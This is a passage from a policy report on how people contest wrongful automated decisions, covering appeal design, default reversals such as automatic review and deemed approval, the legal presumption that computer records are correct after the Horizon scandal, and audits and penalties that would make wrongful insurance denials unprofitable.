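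Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude systems that apply fixed if-then criteria, since these exercise no discretion. But a fixed rule can produce the same error in thousands of cases, as Robodebt's did.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Nick van Terheyden knew why Cigna had refused to pay for his vitamin D test, but he didn't get the denial overturned until seven months after the test. Stewart argues that most research and regulation focuses on giving people reasons for decisions, although a challenge can also fail in four other ways. The table lists his five types of failure with short examples, some from his paper.

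| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | A doctor receives a denial letter with the reason left blank. |
| Explanation without evidence | A hotel tells a guest that a sensor detected smoke but won't share the readings. |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform tells a user when and why it removed a post but accepts no appeals. |
| Forum without standards | A platform's reviewers decide appeals without any published criteria. |
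| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct the record. |

These failures can occur one after another, so fixing one may not help much. If a fifth of the remaining people with valid cases drop out at each of the five stages, about 33 in 100 will get a correction. A law that completely removes the first obstacle would raise that number to about 41.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. Of the 120 that had ended, plaintiffs succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference, and people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost in all four cases.

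Stewart acknowledges that this doesn't prove access causes success. Plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove. Stewart also coded every case alone, counting plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system and as having none if they made only general claims. A case could therefore end up in the "access" group because it was stronger. The study also leaves out everyone who gave up before starting a formal challenge.

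Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves so that they can get evidence without a lawsuit. In his example, a hiring system gives Maria, 58, a score of 0.42, below its cutoff of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Each person could run up to 50 such tests, and the company would not have to reveal how its model works.

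Testing the system with queries could expose problems that an explanation would hide, and it would be much cheaper than a lawsuit, but it would add work for people already struggling with the paperwork. Stewart estimates that a standard set of tests would take 10 to 15 queries, so a company could be required to run them automatically and send the results with the decision. Patients whose insurers say a document is missing would usually learn more from their claim file than from these tests. Stewart's taxonomy has no separate category for the time and effort of a challenge. Someone could have the reasons, the evidence, a fair forum and an effective remedy, and still give up because they were too ill or busy to use them.

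### Making an appeal easier

Few researchers have tested appeal designs on people with real disputes. The table lists six ways to make decisions easier to contest and the closest evidence for each.

| Measure | What it saves the person | What remains | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | Finding out that they can contest, and how | Evidence, forms and waiting | Letters in Pennsylvania raised food assistance enrollment |
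| Pre-filled appeal | Copying details the organization already has | Missing evidence and waiting | Letters that also offered personal help raised it further |
| One-step submission | Finding the right office, printing and mailing | Preparing the case and waiting | Simulated renters with assistants canceled an extra far more often online than by phone |
| Deadline for the decision-maker | Some of the wait | All the work before filing | No direct test |
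| Evidence sent with the decision | Requesting the file and waiting for it | Understanding the file | Stewart's court cases |
| Equal-effort rule | Unnecessary steps and questions | Learning and waiting | Researchers' inspection of a prototype |

None of this evidence establishes that a design leads to more correct reversals of denied claims. The Pennsylvania experiment is the strongest evidence, but it tested extra help with applications, not appeals, and that help came from people rather than forms. The Reddit experiment tested appeals, but it made them harder. An insurer could test designs with the same kind of randomized trial as for AI appeal tools, comparing its usual denial letter with a plainer one and with a pre-filled appeal that has the claim file attached.

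Many people who don't contest a denial are unsure they have the right to or don't know whom to contact. In draft rules from August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) tried to address both problems through the notices people receive. A notice would have to name any factor that caused an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580, list any missing information, and link directly to the request page, which people could use at any hour. Anyone who asked for instructions by phone or mail would get them within 24 hours.

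The August draft let companies refuse to accept missing information, even a single document, until the person formally requested human review. An upload link that also counted as a request for review would remove this extra step with little added work. The department has since revised the draft.

Pre-filling an appeal form should save people more effort than a better notice, because the organization already knows the claim number, the decision and its own reasons. The person would need to add only what was wrong or missing. Pennsylvania has simplified part of the process by letting people request an independent review of an insurance denial online. But a pre-filled form could mislead people if the organization wrote their argument for them, so the argument section should stay blank or be filled in by someone independent.

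Deadlines help only after someone has filed, and only if missing them has consequences. WISeR's three-day limit didn't prevent long delays in New Jersey. Colorado's statute gives a company 30 days to send its notice but sets no time limit for the human review. A patient whose nursing care is ending, or a tenant who needs somewhere to live, could win the review too late for it to matter.

If companies automatically sent their evidence with each decision, people would not have to request it separately. Hertz could attach the "before" and "after" photographs to every bill, and an insurer could send the relevant part of the claim file with each denial. Companies might reasonably withhold details that would help someone commit fraud, but that concern hardly applies to a patient's own medical notes.

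### The equal-effort rule

A more general approach limits how hard an organization can make it to undo something. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule requiring companies to make canceling a subscription as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary cost-benefit analysis. The FTC has begun work on a new rule, and state laws on automatic renewals remain in force.

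The rule never defined "as simple as", which Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues (2026) try to do in *Redesigning Trust*. They count navigation steps (S), required inputs (I) and prompts that interrupt the user, such as offers to stay (P). The total effort is

C = w₁S + w₂I + w₃P

The weights reflect how burdensome each kind of action is, which nobody has measured reliably. The table applies two sets of weights, the second of which is invented, to the paper's illustrative example.

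| | Steps | Inputs | Prompts | Effort with weights 1, 1.5 and 2 | Effort with weights 1, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing up | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Canceling | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Canceling takes more effort than signing up under the first set of weights and less under the second, so a company could pass by choosing favorable weights. Awakan and colleagues show that canceling is no harder than signing up under every set of weights only if none of its three counts is higher. If one count is higher, putting all the weight on it makes canceling harder. An inspector can therefore check the rule by counting, without deciding how annoying a prompt is. In the example, canceling fails because it has more steps and more prompts than signing up.

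Awakan and colleagues also propose fixed limits, because a company could otherwise make signing up tedious to justify a tedious exit. They count a required phone call as a separate step, but a call can take far longer than a click. The rule also doesn't account for misleading wording or the time a person spends waiting for an answer. The researchers checked their credit card prototype by going through its screens and did not test it with users.

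The rule needs some changes before it can apply to appeals, because someone contesting a denial often has to provide new information, while someone canceling a credit card rarely does. A better limit would bar an organization from asking for anything it already has. Fixed limits would also matter more for appeals, because an agency with a 70-question application could otherwise defend a 70-question appeal.

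Many people who need to appeal also did nothing to start the process. A hospital usually files a patient's insurance claim, and a Hertz scanner can produce a damage bill when the renter has only returned the car. If contesting that bill could take no more effort than receiving it, the review would have to start automatically, because even the shortest appeal form would require more effort.

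## Changing what happens when nobody appeals

Some rules start the review, or make the payment, without the claimant filing anything. Under such a rule, called a default reversal, the claimant wins or gets a second look unless the organization acts to prevent it. In the gain formula, an organization that wrongly denies claims keeps the money it owes to everyone who doesn't contest the denial. A full default reversal takes that money away, but most existing rules are only partial reversals.

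| Rule | Example | What it changes in the gain formula |
|---|---|---|
| An outside reviewer checks any denial the insurer upholds on appeal | Medicare Advantage | Raises w, the success rate, for people who filed a first appeal |
| A late decision counts as an approval | Michigan's prior authorization law | Removes the gain from stalling, but not from denying |
| Benefits continue during an appeal | US welfare programs | Raises a, the contest rate, because people can afford to wait |
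| Doctors with good records skip prior authorization | Texas | Leaves the insurer fewer requests to deny |
| The company pays without a claim | British broadband, US airlines | Makes a almost irrelevant |

### Automatic outside review

In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal, even in part, automatically goes to an outside reviewer, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. The insurer has 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about care the patient hasn't yet received, and 72 hours if it's urgent, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*. The outside reviewer has the same limits.

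But the patient or doctor still has to file the first appeal, and few do. At the 2024 rates, every 1,000 prior authorization denials led to 115 appeals. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 93 of the appealed denials and upheld about 22. Automatic review therefore reached those 22 cases and any partial reversals, but none of the 885 denials that nobody appealed.

This does little to change the insurer's incentive. Suppose one person in ten appeals the denial of the earlier $1,000 claim, and the insurer reverses half of the wrongful denials that people appeal. It then gains $935 per wrongful denial. If an outside reviewer corrects four-fifths of the appealed wrongful denials that the insurer upholds, the share reversed, w, rises from 50 to 90 percent, but the gain falls only to $895. If every denial went to review without an appeal, and reviewers still reversed 90 percent of the wrongful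 ones, the insurer would keep an average of $100 per wrongful denial before costs. It would spend $100 handling the review and $5 issuing the denial, so it would lose an average of $5 on each.

An insurer can also keep a case from going automatically to the outside reviewer by dismissing the appeal, for instance because a relative filed it without the right form. The patient then has to request a review of the dismissal.

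The reviewer also has to apply the right criteria. The Federation of American Hospitals (2024) asked CMS to give Maximus, the contractor for these reviews until May 2026, guidance that Medicare Advantage insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules. Hospitals have a financial interest in that request, but if a reviewer applied the insurer's stricter criteria, automatic review would repeat the original mistake.

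Reviewing every denial would be expensive. At an assumed $200 each, outside reviews of the 4.1 million prior authorization denials in 2024 would have cost about $820 million, or roughly $23 for each of today's 35 million members. If 13 percent of denials were wrong, as in the inspector general's 2019 sample, the reviews would cost about $1,500 per wrongful denial. That would be reasonable when the denied care is a nursing-facility stay, but far too much when it is a $300 scan. Medicare could start with nursing-facility admissions, where the stakes are high and insurers reverse nearly every appealed denial.

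### Approval when a deadline passes

Under a law Michigan passed in 2022, a prior authorization request counts as granted if the insurer doesn't approve it, deny it or ask for more information in time. Lawyers call this deemed approval. Since mid-2024, the limit for ordinary requests has been seven days. Such a rule would have helped in New Jersey, where letters due in three days took 23 days in some WISeR cases.

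Medicare Advantage has nearly the opposite rule. If an insurer misses its 30-day deadline for an appeal, the appeal counts as denied and goes to the outside reviewer, according to Medicare Interactive. The patient doesn't have to chase the insurer but may wait another 30 days for an answer.

Deemed approval is weak because it penalizes insurers only for failing to respond, and software now lets them respond to every request at little cost. An insurer that misses the deadline pays the $1,000, but denying a valid request instead gains it $895 on average. An insurer running out of time therefore does best to deny every request left in the queue, unless somebody reviews those denials too.

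The insurer can also ask for more information. In Michigan, such a request suspends the insurer's deadline, and a new period begins only when the doctor replies. Some requests are necessary, but others are like the ones the inspector general found for test results that weren't needed. A law could limit the insurer to one round of questions, drawn from a list it had published in advance, so that doctors would know what to send the first time.

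Deemed approval also lets through requests that a careful reviewer would have refused. For most scans this only wastes money, but unnecessary surgery can injure the patient. Clinics could exploit the rule by using AI to send more requests than an insurer can read in a week. To guard against this, insurers would probably automate more of their denials.

### Benefits that continue during an appeal

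Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City ended people's welfare payments after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, and offered a full hearing only after the money stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the hearing must come first, because ending the payments could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits."

Continued payment changes who goes without money during the dispute, but not who wins if nobody appeals. A family that can't pay its rent may accept a wrong decision or miss the hearing because it has had to move, so payments during the appeal should raise a. They also take away whatever the agency gained from delay. HMRC did the reverse in 2025, when it stopped Child Benefit with its first letter.

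Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, expected the ruling to hurt the people it was meant to help. He argued that if a government couldn't easily stop paying benefits, it would investigate applicants exhaustively before it started. This is a real danger, because those investigations would shift the burden from current recipients to applicants, who may be just as poor. An agency can reduce the danger by holding hearings quickly, so that each mistaken approval costs less.

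The Supreme Court limited the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), holding that the government could end Social Security disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. Congress later let people keep their payments while they appeal a finding that they have recovered. They have 60 days to appeal, but they generally have to ask for continued payments within 10 days of receiving the notice. Someone who takes three weeks to find help can still appeal but may have nothing to live on in the meantime.

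People who keep their benefits during an appeal may have to pay the money back if they lose. Suppose a woman receives $1,000 a month, her appeal takes six months, and she thinks she has an even chance of winning. If she keeps her payments, she has an even chance of owing $6,000. This risk discourages people from appealing just to collect a few more months of benefits, but it also discourages honest people who underestimate their chances. Agencies can waive such debts, but the person has to make another request.

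### Doctors who skip prior authorization

Texas's 2021 "gold card" law tried to prevent unnecessary denials by exempting some doctors from review. If an insurer had approved at least 90 percent of a doctor's requests for a service over six months, it had to stop requiring prior authorization from that doctor for that service. The doctor didn't have to apply. *Texas' "Goldcarding" law* (Bowden, 2023) presented the first results on behalf of the state's insurance department.

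Only 3 percent of doctors and other providers received an exemption, even though insurers had been approving 85 percent of requests before the law took effect. The main obstacle was that insurers had to evaluate a provider only after at least five requests for the same service. Because they required authorization for 3,000 separate services, only 4 percent of providers had enough requests for even one of them. About three-quarters of the providers whom insurers evaluated passed the 90 percent threshold.

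A single denial was also enough to make a doctor with so few requests fail. One denial in nine requests left an approval rate of 89 percent. If that denial was wrong and nobody contested it, the insurer could keep reviewing the doctor because of its own mistake.

Bowden listed several ways to increase the law's effect, such as evaluating a full year of requests, grouping similar services and combining data from an insurer's affiliated companies. A bill on the subject failed in 2023.

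Doctors also had trouble learning whether they were exempt. In the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law* (2023), one doctor said no insurer had ever contacted his practice about it. According to a LegiPlex bill analysis (2025), insurers mailed notices that looked different from company to company and were easy to miss for doctors with several offices. But most of the doctors who asked the department why they had heard nothing hadn't met the threshold in the plans the law covers.

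The law did protect the doctors it reached. An exemption lasted at least six months, during which the insurer couldn't refuse payment on medical grounds unless the doctor had misrepresented the care or failed to provide it. The insurer also had to justify resuming its checks. To withdraw the exemption, it had to check a random sample of 5 to 20 claims, find that fewer than 90 percent met its criteria, and offer an independent review.

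### Compensation without a claim

Britain's broadband scheme has the best before-and-after figures. In 2017, the communications regulator Ofcom found that providers paid compensation in only about 15 percent of cases of slow repairs, late installations or missed appointments, according to its announcement on WiredGov. Since April 2019, participating companies have had to pay fixed amounts automatically. Ofcom's *Automatic compensation* explains that customers whose service fails only need to report the fault once. If the company hasn't fixed it after two full working days, it owes them compensation, which should arrive within 30 days of the repair.

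| Period | Compensation paid | Who paid it |
|---|---|---|
| A typical six months before the scheme | About £8 million | All providers |
| July–December 2019 | £20.7 million | The five companies that joined at launch |
| 2023 | £67 million | All participating companies |
| 2024 | £63 million | All participating companies |

The first two rows come from Ofcom (2020) and the last two from ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026). In its first few months, the scheme raised payments to more than two and a half times the earlier level, even though the figure for those months covers only five companies. By 2024, payments were about four times the earlier level. Some of the later growth came from new companies joining and from higher rates. The daily payment for a delayed repair has risen from £8 to £10.34.

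Ofcom had forecast much higher payments of £142 million a year, about nine times what customers had been getting, according to ITPro's *Ofcom reveals automatic compensation for ripped-off broadband customers*. The shortfall could mean that companies now repair faults faster to avoid paying, which would be a success. It could also mean that some companies stayed out, or that Ofcom overestimated the number of faults. The payment totals alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

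Few people were compensated before because hardly anyone will spend an hour on the phone to claim such a small sum. In 2022, companies made 601,000 payments for delayed repairs, according to Ofcom's *Outages lasting more than two days*. The payments averaged £36 but totalled £21.6 million.

The scheme has drawbacks. It took 15 months to set up because companies had to change their billing systems, and Ofcom suspended it early in the pandemic. ISPreview argues that the payments push up bills and discourage small providers from joining. Even if companies passed on the whole £63 million, it would add little more than £2 a year for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households, before administrative costs. The effect on small providers may be more serious, because the scheme is voluntary. The Post Office, which then sold broadband, declined to join in 2019 and told MoneySavingExpert (2019)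 that it would handle complaints "on a case-by-case basis," so its customers still had to complain if they wanted money.

US airlines have a similar duty. A 2024 Department of Transportation rule requires an airline that cancels or greatly delays a flight to refund passengers who turn down the alternatives it offers, without waiting for them to request a refund. Refunds to credit cards are due within seven business days. The airline already knows that it canceled the flight, what the passenger paid and which card to credit, so a claim form would give it no new information. Passengers still have to report a missing bag to get their baggage fee refunded.

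### When a computer record counts as proof

The burden of proof is also a default, and Robodebt moved it to the people accused. English criminal law similarly favours computer records by generally presuming that the computer was working properly.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the current rule and the one it replaced. The last row of the table comes from a House of Lords proposal recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

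| Rule | What the side using the record must show | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | That the computer was working properly, or that any fault didn't affect the record, and that there was no reason to suspect misuse had made it inaccurate | Nothing at first |
| Presumption, since 2000 | Nothing, unless the other side raises doubt | That the software may not have been working |
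| Proposal of March 2026 | That the record is reliable, if the other side can reasonably challenge it and does | A reasonable challenge |

The change in 2000 came as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of those branches, had to cover any shortfall, and faults in Horizon made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting based on its records, according to the Law Gazette. Others paid the Post Office with their own money. Parliament passed an act in 2024 to quash many of the convictions.

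In theory, a sub-postmaster could defeat the presumption by showing that Horizon might be faulty. The Post Office would then have had to prove that it worked. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the system that held the evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters had neither the computing nor the accounting skills to find the faults. During the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge such a record "without having proper access to the system" that produced it.

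Bringing back section 69 might not be enough. It was in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office also prosecuted people over shortfalls shown by Capture, an earlier program. Lord Beamish told the Lords that Capture was faulty too, and that the Post Office was opposing the first of these cases to reach the Court of Appeal. If he is right about the program, section 69's requirement to show that a computer works did not protect Capture's users, perhaps because the courts accepted a routine assurance.

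Proving that every computer works would also be a heavy burden, since many prosecutions rely on digital records. The Ministry of Justice proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or automated fraud findings, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyzer readings. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. Citing a letter from the minister, Lord Arbuthnot countered in the Lords that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt."

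Reform has been slow. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her March proposal in the hope that the government would change the court rules instead. In May, the committee approved draft rules for consultation with the peers who had spoken, but its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft rules as encouraging compliance with existing conditions. The next set of amendments, most of which took effect on October 5, contains nothing on computer evidence. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also postponed a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

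Even the March proposal would have admitted a record that nobody challenged, so it would have done little for a defendant who pleaded guilty because the case looked hopeless. A useful addition would require the system's owner to hand over its error logs and list of known faults before relying on its records. This would be a small burden in an ordinary case, and it would give the accused something to challenge. It would also help in civil disputes over debts and bills, which peers worried the new rules would miss.

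### Where a new default is cheap

Paying without a check makes sense when the likely loss from invalid claims is smaller than the cost of checking. If 5 percent of £36 broadband payments went to people who weren't owed them, the average loss would be £1.80 per payment, less than the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time. Fraud is also difficult here because the company can see from its own records when an engineer missed an appointment, just as an airline can see when a flight was canceled.

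The case is less clear for prior authorization. PHTI estimates that each round of a request costs the two sides about $70 in total. If one request in ten is invalid, checking requests saves money only when the treatment costs more than roughly $700. For a doctor whose requests are valid 95 percent of the time, the threshold is $1,400. These thresholds are probably too low, since they ignore the harm from delays and assume that reviewers catch every invalid request. They still suggest exempting doctors whose requests are usually valid from review for cheap scans well before expensive surgery. For hospital admissions, where CVS estimated that it saved about $11,100 per denial, automatic review of denials is a safer default than automatic approval.

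Automatic payment is riskiest when only the claimant knows the fact that decides the claim. HMRC can't tell from its own files whether every family still lives in Britain, and Michigan paid some people who used false documents during the pandemic. If an agency announced that it would pay any new claim it hadn't disproved within a week, many more people would submit false ones. Continuing payments to someone who has already qualified is safer, because the agency has checked them once and can limit its loss to the payments it makes while it investigates.

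Reversing the default usually costs least when the organization is demanding money rather than refusing to pay it. If Hertz had to have an employee confirm damage before charging a renter, or a benefits agency had to prove a debt before collecting it, either could still recover what it was owed, with little lost interest. Some debtors will disappear in the meantime, and proving a debt takes staff time, so small debts may no longer be worth pursuing. But if a small debt is too expensive for an agency to prove, the agency can hardly expect the person it accuses to bear the expense of disproving it.

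## Audits and penalties

Where the default is unchanged, outside audits can still find errors that nobody contested, and penalties can make those errors unprofitable. The table lists six kinds of audit and a way to game each one.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Who judges | Result | How an organization could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | All denials and appeals | The organization counts its own decisions | Denial and overturn rates | Relabel denials as withdrawn or incomplete requests |
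| Random re-examination | A random sample of denials, contested or not | Independent doctors or claims experts | Share of denials that were wrong | Leave helpful documents out of the files |
| Before-and-after comparison | Decisions made with and without a new model | Experts who reread cases where the outcomes differ | Change in denials and errors | Tighten the old rules just before the comparison |
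| Model inspection | Training target, inputs and logged decisions | Engineers with access to the system | Gap in denial rates between equally valid claims | Show the auditor a different version |
| Sludge audit | Each step a person must take | Usually the organization's own staff | Minutes, cost and a difficulty rating | Time an easy case |
| Test customers | Attempts to use the procedure | Outsiders who know what the organization owes | Share of testers who succeed | Recognize testers and treat them better |

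### Sampling decisions

Publishing denial rates costs regulators little, and large differences between companies suggest which ones to investigate. In June 2024, insurers' denial rates for nursing-facility admission ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, according to HHS OIG. These rates don't establish which insurers denied requests wrongly, because some may receive weaker requests. HHS OIG wants CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. Those data would show changes hidden by a company-wide average, such as the rise in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials. A California bill, AB 682, would have required monthly figures, including the number of contested claims that insurers denied after AI had processed or reviewed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 363* (2025), an analysis of a related bill.

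To estimate how many denials are wrong, an auditor has to re-examine a random sample. The number of denials needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected share of wrongful denials, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. If p is about 13 percent, as in the inspector general's 2022 report, a margin of 3 percentage points requires a sample of about 480 denials. Halving the margin requires about 1,930. A very large insurer needs a sample of about the same size as a medium-sized one, though an insurer that issues only a few thousand denials can use a smaller one. At an assumed $200 per review, 480 reviews would cost $96,000.

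The auditor should draw the sample after the insurer has issued the denials, so that the insurer can't take special care with the cases it expects to be checked. The auditor should also get records directly from the patient's doctor, since the insurer's file may be incomplete. Even then, the sample leaves out patients who gave up before a denial.

About every three years, California's main health insurance regulator asks each health plan for a log of denials and reviews some of them. If it chose those denials at random and published the share that were wrong, the public would have an error rate for each plan.

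### Checking a model

Many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, according to Mello and colleagues. A regulator can still compare denial rates before and after an insurer introduces a model, but other changes at the same time may affect the result. Running the old and new systems on the same requests is better.

Suppose the old system denies 100 of 1,000 requests and the new one denies 130. They agree on 80 denials, so the new system alone denies 50 and the old one alone denies 20. Experts need to reread only those 70 files to compare the two systems. If 30 of the 50 requests and 10 of the 20 were valid, the new system makes 20 more wrongful denials per 1,000 requests and catches 10 more invalid requests. The comparison doesn't detect errors among the 80 shared denials, so the auditor still needs a random sample to estimate the total error rate.

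Auditors can inspect the model for a training target that rewards wrongful denials, such as savings minus the cost of appeals. Inputs that stand in for the likelihood of appeal are harder to find. An auditor could train a separate model on the same inputs to predict who appeals. Independent doctors would then identify a set of valid requests, and the auditor would compare the denial rates for people likely and unlikely to appeal. If the insurer denied 12 percent of the valid requests from people least likely to appeal but only 4 percent from those most likely to, the system's errors would be falling more heavily on people unlikely to contest them.

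The auditor should look for this pattern in the insurer's logged decisions as well as in the model, because managers could also produce it by telling staff which requests to scrutinize.

### Timing each step

An insurer could decide most claims correctly and still make its mistakes very hard to contest. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein called on governments and companies to regularly measure the burdens they impose. They would review existing requirements, choose the least burdensome way to achieve each goal, and check that the benefits justify the burdens. An audit can assign a monetary value to people's time or judge whether a burden is out of proportion to its purpose.

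In an experiment on mail-in forms that Sunstein describes, people thought they had about an 80 percent chance of mailing in a form within 30 days, but only 31 percent did. Reminders made no difference, and neither did telling people how rarely others had followed through. When the researchers removed the need to print and sign a page, the share rose to about 54 percent. With that change, a company offering a $200 rebate through such a form would pay out about $46,000 more per 1,000 customers. A company that profits from a step like this has little reason to audit it voluntarily.

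Governments have used the method more readily. The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) calculates time and cost and rates each step on a set of scales, according to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*. In a trial, changes to a tree giveaway program cut the time customers needed by 73 percent, saving them time worth A$213 per order. The state has since done more than 110 audits. In one exercise, ten teams timed their agencies' complaint procedures and found wide differences at each stage, according to a talk published in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*. Slower agencies could then learn from faster ones or explain why they needed more time.

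The OECD's *Fixing frictions* describes a joint program with New South Wales in which 16 governments from 14 countries tried such audits. Their method also covers the effort of finding information, choosing between unclear options and understanding instructions, along with emotions such as stress and stigma. Someone contesting a denied claim may find even a short form too confusing or distressing to finish.

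Self-audits can miss problems that staff have learned to work around. At the state's heritage agency, an employee from another team tried to nominate an item for the heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate. Timing only the people who finish also makes a bad procedure look faster than it is. If nine people finish in ten minutes each and the tenth gives up, the average is still ten minutes, so an audit should record where people drop out.

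A drop in appeals doesn't by itself show whether a procedure has improved or become worse. One NSW agency received fewer requests for internal review after it started sending clearer outcome letters and acknowledging people's bad experiences, according to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026). People may have understood the decisions and accepted them, or a sympathetic letter may have persuaded some to accept a mistake. Re-examining a sample of the complaints would help tell these explanations apart.

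### Test customers and software agents

The same guide recommends asking outsiders to lodge test complaints. Software could do this on a much larger scale. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) sent an agent built on the language model GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law lets people request the data these companies hold about them. The agent had to find out how to make a request, go through the online form and identify any of eight kinds of obstacle, such as conflicting instructions or unnecessary steps.

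For comparison, a person in California first went through the procedure at 100 of the sites. Two researchers then labelled the obstacles using recordings, screenshots and notes. They often disagreed at first, but agreed more after discussing the unclear cases. Neither the person nor the agent submitted a request, so the study tested the steps up to the final button, but not whether a company replied.

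The agent finished the procedure at 87 of the 100 sites. At those sites, 87 percent of its judgments about whether an obstacle was present were correct. When it reported an obstacle, it was right 88 percent of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the obstacles the researchers had found. It was good at noticing extra steps but missed about 60 percent of hidden information. When it was given only definitions of the obstacles, without examples, its accuracy fell to 71 percent.

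Sun and colleagues then ran the agent on the other 356 sites. It finished 79 percent of them and reported unreasonable barriers on about half of those, such as a demand for government identification or a separate app. About a quarter of its failures across all the sites came from security measures that the researchers did not try to get around, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Newer models would probably handle complicated forms better, but a regulator may still need companies to let its testing software in. Companies could then easily recognize the software, so human testers should repeat some of the tests.

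With this error rate, an agent could choose which procedures a person should inspect, but its reports alone would be a poor basis for fines. Customer-service bots would be easier to test. A regulator could send simulated customers with valid refund claims to a company's live bot, much as KnownLieBench does in the laboratory, and count how many get what the company owes them. Testing health insurance appeals is harder because a fake patient would need a policy and medical records. A regulator could instead recruit real patients whose denials independent doctors consider wrong, and record what happens when they appeal.

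### The penalty that removes the gain

Once an auditor finds wrongful denials, a regulator has to decide how much to charge for them. Setting the gain in the earlier formula to zero and solving for the penalty on each reversal gives

F = [V(1 − aw) − ac − d] / (aw)

In the earlier example, the claim is worth $1,000 (V), 10 percent of people contest (a), 90 percent of contests succeed (w), each contest costs $100 (c) and each denial costs $5 (d). Without a penalty, the gain from a wrongful denial is $895. Only 9 percent of wrongful denials are reversed, so to cancel that gain, the penalty for each reversal has to be $895 divided by 0.09, or about $9,900, roughly ten times the value of the claim.

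The next table compares this with a penalty for each error found in a random 5 percent sample of denials, assuming that auditors catch every error in the sample.

| Share who contest a wrongful denial | Break-even penalty per reversal | Break-even penalty per error in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,700 | $11,900 |
| 10% | $9,900 | $17,900 |
| 2% | $54,200 | $19,500 |
| 0.3% | $367,400 | $19,800 |

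The penalty per reversal needed to cancel an insurer's gain from wrongful denials depends heavily on how often people contest, which gives the insurer a reason to target people who are unlikely to contest. Suppose that half of all people contest 18 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent, for an average of 10 percent. With a $9,900 penalty, an insurer that can't tell the two groups apart gains almost nothing from wrongful denials. If it can tell them apart and denies only the group that rarely contests, it gains about $800 per wrongful denial.

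When audits sample denials at random, each wrongful denial has the same 5 percent chance of leading to a penalty, so predicting who will appeal doesn't help the insurer avoid one. At that rate, a $20,000 penalty removes the gain from a wrongful denial even when nobody contests it.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked one in 20 correct denials as errors, each correct denial would carry an average penalty of $50, and the insurer would save money by paying many small invalid claims. Having a panel confirm each error that auditors find, as the inspector general did in some cases, would reduce this problem. Auditors also have to check approvals, or an insurer could avoid penalties by approving everything.

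A sample large enough to measure an insurer's error rate may be too small to deter errors if the regulator charges a fixed penalty only for the errors it finds. For an insurer with 100,000 denials, a sample of 480 covers fewer than one in 200, so the penalty per error found would have to exceed $200,000 to match a charge of $1,000 for every wrongful denial. The regulator could instead apply the sample's error rate to all 100,000 denials. If 13 percent of the sample were wrong, it would charge for an estimated 13,000 wrongful denials, or $13 million at $1,000 each. Charging for only 10 percent, the low end of the margin of error, would protect the insurer from an unlucky sample, but the charge per denial would have to rise to about $1,300 to recover the same amount.

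### The fines and damages available now

Actual fines in Medicare are far below these levels. CMS penalized 14 companies for 18 violations based on its 2024 audits, according to WilmerHale's *2024 CMS Audit and Enforcement Report* (2025). CMS sets fines using factors such as the number of members affected and the nature of the violation. Healthcare Dive calculated that fines on Medicare Advantage and drug plans passed $3 million in the first four months of 2025, compared with less than $2 million in the previous four years combined.

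Most of that money was for violations that had little to do with denials. In January 2025, CMS fined seven plans $2.49 million for violations involving out-of-pocket limits, cost-sharing and subsidies, according to Becker's *CMS Medicare fines keep coming*. In April, it fined seven plans a total of $434,652 for problems with drug coverage and appeals that delayed medication and led to improper denials. CMS's report for contract year 2025 lists only about $1.54 million in penalties, evidently because it covers a different set of cases. Most of those cases also concerned cost-sharing and payment failures, according to the AHA, the hospitals' trade association.

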